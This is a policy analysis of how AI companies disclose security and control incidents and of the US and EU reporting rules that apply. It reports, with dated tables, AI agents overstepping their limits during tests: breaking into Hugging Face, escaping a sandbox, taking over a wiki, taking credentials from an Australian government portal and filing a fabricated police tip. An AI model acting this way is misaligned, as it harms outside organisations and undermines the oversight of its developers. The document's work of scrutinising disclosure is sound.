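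In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the material for the benefit of China. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the espionage counts did not require prosecutors to show that Beijing had ordered the theft, Courthouse News reported. They had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

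Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence but let the seven for trade-secret theft stand. In an earlier order, which MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes, he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up, Zhisuan. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

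The Justice Department is appealing the ruling on espionage, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money, which MiraclePlus denies in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

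A US court has upheld a verdict that an employee stole AI secrets from Google for a Chinese business, but not that he did it for the Chinese state. Ding was an insider with a valid login, so his case is better evidence of how hard attribution is than of how hackers behave. Prosecutors knew who the thief was and had his files and business plans, but they still could not prove a link to the government. Proving such a link beyond reasonable doubt is much harder than suspecting one, but OpenAI's executives were trying to rule one out with much less information.

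The timing of Ding's intentions raises a further problem for the executives' reasoning. The charges concerned files he took between May 2022 and April 2023, and the judge found too little evidence that he had the Chinese government in mind during that period. By late 2023, however, the evidence suggested that he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). OpenAI's hacker could likewise have had no government ties in April 2023, as the executives believed, and sought them later that year.

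## How AI companies have disclosed incidents since 2023

The public learned about the 2023 breach only from a newspaper, but one case can't show whether AI companies disclose incidents well when disclosure is voluntary. Many more incidents became public in 2025 and 2026, and companies' record in disclosing them is mixed. Where the dates are known, companies told the affected organisation within a month of discovering an incident, and sometimes within days. But they often took months to discover it, and they kept some incidents from the public until a victim or a journalist revealed them.

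Most of the newer cases are control incidents, in which a company's own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) cause the problem. An agent that enters another organisation's systems leaves traces there, so its developer has to expect that someone else may make the incident public.

### Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

On 26 November 2025, OpenAI announced a customer data breach and began writing to those affected. A hacker had broken into Mixpanel, a supplier whose software OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for developers, and copied names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details. According to OpenAI's announcement, Mixpanel discovered the theft on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November.

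In 2023, OpenAI disclosed the ChatGPT bug but not the forum breach, so its rule seemed to be to tell people when their own data was involved. The Mixpanel disclosure fits that rule, and it was also less embarrassing to make because the fault was a supplier's. It is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle another theft of its research.

Hugging Face's conduct in July 2026 is a better comparison. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last action and before OpenAI had publicly identified the agents as its own. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. It later described the two flaws that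 had let them in.

So Hugging Face could have argued, much as OpenAI's executives did in 2023, that customers had lost almost nothing, but it disclosed the break-in anyway. The comparison isn't perfect, because this intrusion went much deeper than a staff forum. The agents downloaded source code and gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers, Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg. But an AI company evidently can announce a break-in within days, while it is still investigating.

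### Four dates for each incident

The table gives the dates needed to judge whether a company was slow to notice an incident, slow to tell the victim or slow to tell the public. It includes the 2023 breach for comparison. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Affected party told | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2023 breach:** a hacker read OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff, April 2023 | 4 July 2024, by the New York Times |
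| **Mixpanel:** a hacker copied data about OpenAI's customers | By 9 November 2025 | 9 November, by Mixpanel | From 26 November | 26 November, by OpenAI |
| **Hugging Face:** OpenAI's agents broke in during a hacking test | 9–13 July 2026 | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| **Medicare portal:** an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government site | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | 10 September | By 13 October |
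| **German wiki:** OpenAI's agents took over a disused website | Spring 2026 | — | — | Early September, by Reuters |
| **Outside chatbot:** an OpenAI agent escaped its test area and queried it | 20 September 2026 | Within minutes | — | By 25 September, by OpenAI |
| **Three organisations:** Claude models entered real systems during hacking tests | From April 2026 | By 23 July | 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
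| **Anthropic's fourth case:** an early Claude model entered outside systems | January 2026 | August | — | 9 September, by Anthropic |
| **Police tip:** a Claude model sent in an invented tip about a murder | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, by the police and Anthropic |
| **Visa forms:** a Claude model submitted 20 applications to the State Department | May and August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, by Anthropic, which did not name the department |
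| **Meta:** a model hacked an outside company | — | — | — | Early August 2026 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. OpenAI says only that the Medicare breach happened in June. The exact day comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. IT-Online quotes OpenAI's statement that it found the breach in mid-August, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* gives the date of the notice to Australia. An Anadolu Agency report gives the starting date for Anthropic's three break-ins, and maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*, a blog summary of Anthropic's account, gives the notification date.

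The exact dates of the police tip come from PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). PJ Media is partisan, but Hoefer gives the same sequence of July, late September and early October.

PJ Media's dates for the visa forms are more doubtful. It puts 19 of the 20 in August 2025, which would mean that Anthropic missed them for more than a year. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, from its Greek edition, places them in August 2026, which fits Hoefer's account better. On that date, Anthropic would have detected the forms sooner, but its model would have sent most of them after the company started searching its records for such incidents in July.

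### Who spoke first

Anthropic was the first to disclose its own three break-ins, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it encouraged other AI companies to search their records. OpenAI has more often disclosed incidents after someone else did. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after third parties had reported it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story.

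The agents' takeover of the German wiki is the closest parallel to the 2023 breach. OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it, and Reuters revealed it months later. OpenAI then said that it had not considered the takeover a security incident and that the behaviour resembled something it had already reported. As in 2023, people inside the company decided that an incident was too minor to announce. The site was dormant, so there was probably nobody to notice and complain.

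After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised to develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach. It evidently found its earlier practice hard to defend, though it may have been right that the episode did little harm.

The result was OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports of models behaving in ways the company had not intended. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives dates for two of them. In October 2025 a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source, and in April 2026 a group of agents shared files with each other by posting them publicly. The public heard about the first incident after roughly eleven months and the second after roughly five.

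Under the framework, employees can flag an incident to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate. OpenAI hopes to publish some cases before it has finished investigating them, which would be an improvement. It also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Until it does, people inside the company will still judge whether an incident is worth announcing, as they did in April 2023.

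Anthropic published a report on its October cases on 9 October, and the Philadelphia police issued a press release about the false tip that morning, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The report did not name the agencies, and Anthropic said some of the affected parties had requested this. The New York Times reported on the visa forms, and a State Department spokesman gave their number, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A company that notifies a public body no longer controls when the public finds out. But the police and the State Department had learned about the incidents from Anthropic, so it would be unfair to say that the press and the police forced the news out.

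Meta's case became public in early August. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) links Meta's confirmation to a Wall Street Journal story about a Meta model that had hacked an outside company. Google confirmed its own case after press reports.

Testers and targets have also published some incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory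 Labs.

OpenAI's cases suggest that a company discloses an incident sooner when someone else could disclose it. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion within days, when the victim had already gone public, but took months to disclose incidents that hardly anyone outside the company could have noticed. Anthropic's July disclosure is some evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic went looking for the break-ins and disclosed them a week after stopping its tests. But it did so just after OpenAI's announcement, when every AI company could expect questions about its own agents.

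### Slow to notice or slow to tell

For the control incidents with enough dates, the companies spent longer failing to notice the problem than deciding whom to tell.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | About 58 days | About 26 days | At most 33 days |
| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Visa forms | About one to five months | One to two weeks or so | 1 day |
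| Three organisations | Three to four months for the earliest | About 4 days | 3 days |

The companies had too much material to read by hand. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and used AI to pick out material for people to examine.

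But much of the delay came from the companies not looking for incidents. Both held the older records for months and began these reviews only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, because it had found suspicious transcripts, so some of the incidents were evidently not hard to find.

OpenAI detected the escape of 20 September much faster. California's attorney general alleges that the company noticed within minutes that an agent had reached an outside chatbot, although the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. OpenAI reported the incident within five days, according to the Press Trust of India. By then the company was watching its agents much more closely and was under heavy outside pressure, so it is hard to say whether the monitoring or the pressure made it respond faster.

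#### The warning signs before Hugging Face

OpenAI had also seen early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face intrusion. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed that models under test had got onto the open internet. This was 44 days before the first recorded action in the Hugging Face attack and 56 days before OpenAI's public statement. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

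It is unclear how OpenAI learned of the July incident. Metz and Stone, summarising OpenAI's report, write that the company's response began with an alert about agents tampering with its research systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if the alert seemed at first to concern only OpenAI's systems. In either account, OpenAI did not discover the attack while it was happening, so it could not have warned Hugging Face in time.

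#### The 84 days before Australia heard

The Medicare case is the clearest example of a company delaying disclosure of an incident it knew about. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach and about 26 days after discovering it. On 26 August, between the discovery and the notice, it published its fullest account of a different incident, the Hugging Face intrusion. It sent the notice to Australia to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of address, and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman.

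The agent had been researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says the agent retrieved internal files and credentials from the Medicare statistics service and wrote files there, but reached no individual patient records. The 26 days probably mattered, because the site's operators could not change the credentials or check what the agent had left behind until they heard about the breach. This notice was more useful to Australian officials than news of the 2023 breach would have been to OpenAI's users, who could have done almost nothing with it.

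OpenAI's review also found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies. Its agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from the Victorian health department. A model obtained technical information about the system at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI says none of this exposed individual records.

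The Philadelphia police also complained about the delay in their case, which they put at about two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. The remaining nine days were not very long, but Anthropic only had to tell the police that a tip was false. The delay did no apparent harm because a spam filter had stopped the tip before any homicide detective saw it. Otherwise, detectives could have spent weeks on a lead that Anthropic's records would have shown to be invented.

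### The companies' defence

Anthropic defended itself in July by saying that it tests models before release to find out what they can do, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is a fair answer to people who think a well-run company would never have such incidents, but it doesn't explain why a company should take months to find them.

Anthropic said that the incidents it disclosed in October were less severe than earlier ones and had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for 20 incomplete visa forms that nobody processed and a tip that went to spam. Anthropic still notified each agency and briefed the White House, which is better than staying silent because the incidents were minor.

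OpenAI's fullest defence came from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, who spoke to journalists in Singapore by video on 15 October. He said the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident it has identified an incident. Some governments want a deep analysis before the company approaches them, and others want to hear as soon as it knows, so he wanted each government to set its own deadline. He also thought common international standards would help.

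Lehane has a point about the conflicting demands. An early warning may be wrong, and a ministry may waste time on a vague message about possible agent activity. But a company can satisfy both sorts of government by sending a short notice first and the analysis later. In the Australian case, OpenAI could have written in August that an agent had entered the Medicare site and taken credentials, and that the company was still working out the details. Governments' different preferences also don't explain the use of a public mailbox.

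His standard also gives the company a lot of discretion, because the company decides when it is "confident". Singapore had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to share them once it was confident, but did not commit to a number of days. Lehane said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline. The White House had also begun demanding immediate disclosure that month.

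OpenAI apologized for the Australian delay. "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," it said in a statement reported by IT-Online. Lehane admitted that the company should have been much faster. OpenAI says it has cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff. It is also working with the Australian government on recommendations for how AI companies should report such incidents. OpenAI never offered a similar apology for its silence about the 2023 breach, though this one came after Australia had complained.

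Both companies have also withheld victims' names to protect them. Lehane said that OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes a general account of what it found and did. This is sensible, since a hospital or small business may not want to reveal a weakness it has not yet fixed. But outsiders cannot easily check a general account, or tell whether two of them describe the same incident.

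### Incidents missing from the public record

The tables can include only incidents that somebody made public, so they probably make the companies look more open than they are. A lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough idea of how many are missing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about the safety of its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then, or about a third.

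The figure of 80 counts cases in which OpenAI says it lost control, not cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Many may have affected nobody outside the company. But Inc. Russia reports California's claim that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, and that most of these episodes had never become public. If that is right, OpenAI has been much readier to notify victims than to inform the public. A confidential notice gives victims most of what they need, but it leaves customers and legislators with a misleadingly low count of incidents.

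Bonta also accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling", alleging that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. No court has ruled on any of these claims, and a plaintiff has an incentive to describe the defendant as secretive. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the detailed and independent reports published since July. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can disclose a lot about its most famous incident and little about others.

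Suppliers that test models for several AI companies may know about further cases. One such supplier, Irregular, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems. In August 2026 Martin asked whether any other clients had the same problem. Irregular said that its investigation was continuing and it could not "go into further details". It may have owed its clients confidentiality, but its answer leaves open whether other developers had incidents that they did not disclose.

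After the Hugging Face intrusion, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued that "we cannot rely on hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information", Common Dreams reported. OpenAI's own count partly supports his argument, though it also shows that the company was tracking incidents it had not published.

The record contains much less about thefts of research like the one in 2023 than about control incidents. Control incidents began to attract intense public interest in July 2026, and many of them had an outside victim, which a break-in at a staff forum usually does not. A list of AI companies' incidents drawn up in June 2024 would have left out the 2023 breach, and there is no way to know how many similar intrusions are missing from a list drawn up now.

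## What disclosure rules require now, and whether they would cover the 2023 breach

None of the American laws written for AI companies would require a leading AI company to tell anyone if a hacker read its internal research discussions today. California has required reports of some AI incidents since January 2026, New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. But these laws mainly concern harm that a model causes, so a private company that loses only its unpublished methods is about as free to stay silent as OpenAI was in 2023.

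### The definition that three states share

New York and Illinois took much of their wording from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

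Four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

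A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user.

The injury condition makes the rule on stolen weights very weak. A spy could copy the weights of OpenAI's best model, and the company would owe California no report until someone got hurt. By then the theft might be years old, and the company would have to know that the injury resulted from it. The clause on catastrophic risk wouldn't cover the theft either. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the loss of a leading model could well exceed $1 billion, but the clause covers only damage from something the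 model does, not a person's theft of the model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same condition. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which replaced the first version of the law, repeats the words "results in death or bodily injury". The main difference is the reporting deadline. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, if that is earlier.

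Legislators had to fight for that wording. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted to require reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. The final wording matters because a company often suspects an incident long before it finishes investigating. The National Law Review (2026) advises developers not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

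New York is well advanced in setting up its reporting system. Infobae (2026) reported that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will receive the reports, opened an online portal on 10 November 2026. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. Companies must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits. From 2028, large developers must pay for one every year.

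An auditor would see far more of a company's security than any incident report contains, but the Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor is not explicitly required to check whether the company reported everything it should have.

All three states exempt individual reports from their public-records laws, so the public will not see them. The California Legislature explained that such reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hinder the response. Each state will publish an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

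The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, these fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these provisions set no fine for failing to do so.

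### Europe's deadlines and the rule for listed companies

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must then report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights.

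A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds the deadlines. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, a company must send its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the timeline, harm, chain of events and root cause. This is much more than the "short and plain statement" the American states require, so a company would find it harder to be vague about an incident.

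The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and lists the copying of model weights as an example. European regulators would therefore probably expect a report of a theft that California law would not require until someone was injured. This fits a little awkwardly with the Act's own definition, which requires harm, though a company that lost its most valuable model could hardly deny serious harm to property. But the Code covers only incidents that involve a model, so it would not apply to a hacker who read a staff forum unless the messages led the hacker to the model itself.

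Of these rules, only the one from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a public report. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, according to Merken and Scarcella. The rule covers any information on the company's systems, so it applies to stolen research as well as stolen customer data.

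But the four-day deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from the intrusion. Executives who thought a breach was minor, as OpenAI's did, would conclude they had nothing to disclose. They would have more reason to be careful than in 2023, since shareholders could sue if the breach later turned out to be serious.

The SEC rule will soon matter more to AI companies. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article. Once listed, it could have to publicly disclose a theft of its research that the rule would not require a private competitor to disclose. Even before listing, a company selling shares has to describe its material risks accurately, and the SEC has fined companies for describing a breach as only a possibility when it had already happened.

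Another federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, could eventually cover more companies. It requires certain companies to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, but the requirement takes effect only when CISA issues final regulations. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final one to May 2026. Merken and Scarcella did not mention the law in their September 2026 survey of US disclosure duties, which suggests that the requirement was still not in force. Whether it would cover a breach of an AI company's staff forum depends on how the final regulations define a covered company and a serious incident.

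### Federal requests without legal force

In October 2026, the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer writes that the task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. An intrusion like the one in 2023 would seem to qualify. But the instruction, as reported, concerned incidents involving a company's models, and a company could argue that no model was involved when someone stole messages. No statute backs the instruction.

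On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those caused mainly by an attacker, for example one who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

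The 2023 breach was the reverse of a control incident, because a person attacked an AI company's systems. The agencies regard that as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction is sensible, but it means the most detailed federal guidance on AI incidents doesn't cover breaches like OpenAI's.

Some of the practices would still have helped OpenAI. The agencies recommend preserving evidence, keeping logs that an intruder cannot alter, finding the root cause and writing a report afterwards. A company that kept such records would be much better able to tell who had broken into its forum and what they had read, whether or not it told anyone. The agencies also want companies to share near misses, which they define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

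In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also agreed to share certain information with each other. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers security flaws, dangerous capabilities and threats involving "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier models". A company might well have warned its competitors about a break-in under this agreement. But the institute found little detail on how members use it, and the 2023 breach would again be a borderline case because the hacker did not reach a model.

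### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. It copies the first category of the state definition but ends it after the words "the model weights of a frontier model", dropping the condition about death or injury. Loss of control of a model would also count without an injury, so the bill would cover many of the incidents of 2026.

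The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with the Republican Jay Obernolte and two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and it lists no vote.

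The Hugging Face intrusion had become public a week earlier. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said in a statement that the escape of an AI system from its testing environment was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill's reporting channel is confidential, so the government would learn about incidents but the public might not.

The bill would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its sponsors want a single national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The federal rule would be stricter than the state rules on stolen weights but would change nothing for algorithmic secrets. The override covers only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so California's protection for whistleblowers would probably remain in force.

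Overriding state law has been the most disputed part of the project. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the idea had already brought Trahan significant criticism. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

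Congress could create a federal reporting system that avoids duplicate reports without removing the state systems. All three state laws let the state designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and a company can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time, and companies would have to follow any stricter rules the states added.

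The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Moran, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Merken and Scarcella describe a rival Senate proposal, based on a "duty of care", that would let the Secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. This could reveal weak security before a breach occurs.

### The 2023 breach under each rule

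The table applies each rule to the facts of 2023 and to three variants. In the first, the hacker copies model weights but nobody is hurt. In the second, a foreign state rather than a private individual enters the same forum. In the third, the hacker takes personal data. The answers assume the company is large enough for each rule to apply.

| Rule | Facts of 2023 | Weights copied, nobody hurt | Foreign state in the forum | Personal data taken |
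| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| State breach-notification laws | No notice, on the known facts | No notice | No notice | Notice to the people affected, if the law lists that type of data |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably no report | Probably a report within five days | Probably no report | Probably no report, though data-protection law may require one |
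| SEC rule, for a listed company | Public disclosure if material | Public disclosure, almost certainly | Public disclosure if material, which is more likely | Public disclosure if material |
| Critical-infrastructure law | Depends on the final regulations | Depends on the final regulations | Depends on the final regulations | Depends on the final regulations |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | No report | Report within 72 hours | No report | No report |
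| White House request, not binding | Arguably | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
| NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident, not binding | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Given what happened, only the SEC rule could have forced OpenAI to disclose the breach publicly, and only if OpenAI had been a listed company and had judged the breach material. A lone hacker reading internal discussions might not have met that test. Evidence that the hacker had offered the information to a competitor would have made the test much easier to meet.

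The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use almost identical language, and whether a company has to report the theft of model weights depends on the phrase "that results in death or bodily injury."

A foreign state's involvement makes little difference to whether a company must disclose a breach, even though the executives' reasoning depended heavily on who the hacker was. None of the AI laws requires a company to identify the intruder, or to report a breach because the intruder was a spy. The intruder's identity might matter only under the SEC rule, since investors would probably care more about a theft by a government that supports competing companies.

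Rules that apply whoever the intruder was have one advantage, which is that a link to a government can be very hard to prove, as the Linwei Ding case showed. If the duty to report depended on attribution, it would often never take effect, and a company could avoid it by not investigating thoroughly. It would be better to require companies to report serious intrusions whoever was responsible and leave attribution to an agency with more evidence. The states do require reports regardless of who was responsible, but in practice they count an intrusion as serious only if someone was hurt.

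If the hacker had taken personal data, the older breach-notification laws would have done most of the work.

### Whether OpenAI was large enough in 2023

The state AI laws would not have applied to OpenAI in early 2023, whatever the hacker had taken, unless the company had already started training a model much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI has never published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the American threshold. GPT-4 would fall below the threshold even if that estimate were off by a good deal.

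OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was too low for it to count as a large developer under the rules now in California and New York. The threshold is $500 million, and press reports at the time put its 2022 revenue at around $30 million. A company with OpenAI's finances in 2023 could not have been fined under these rules for failing to report.

GPT-4's training compute was probably about twice the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. If the AI Act had existed in its current form, OpenAI would have had to report serious incidents involving the model to the EU but not to California.

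OpenAI's revenue and computing power are now far above the thresholds, but a similar breach would still not be covered because the definition of an incident excludes the theft of forum messages. A company can also hold valuable secrets before it counts as a frontier developer. In early 2023 OpenAI probably had the most advanced language model in the world. The California Legislature reasonably wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a fixed threshold can also exempt a small company whose models are among the most advanced.

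### What an employee can report

The company would not have to report a breach like this, so it matters more whether its employees could. SB 53 gives some of them new rights. It bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling certain people about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

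The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, so it would not have protected the two people who told the Times about the 2023 breach. It also does not adopt the "right to warn" signatories' proposal that employees could go public after other channels failed.

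Under the current rules, Leopold Aschenbrenner would probably have been a covered employee, because he worked on the control of advanced AI and the rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The board also arguably had authority over him. It would have been harder to show that the subject of his memo qualified. He warned that foreign actors could steal weights or key secrets, but he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that this posed a specific danger of mass casualties or enormous damage. In 2024 he said that the theft of GPT-4 would hardly matter.

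If Aschenbrenner had met that requirement, the burden of proof would have favored him in the dispute over his dismissal. An employee has to show only that the protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI and Aschenbrenner disagree about how much the memo contributed to his firing, and under this rule the uncertainty would have counted against OpenAI.

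The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more widely. The theft of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and the model can be below the computing threshold. The wider definition makes it easier for security staff who protect weights to count as covered employees, but it doesn't require the company to report anything more.

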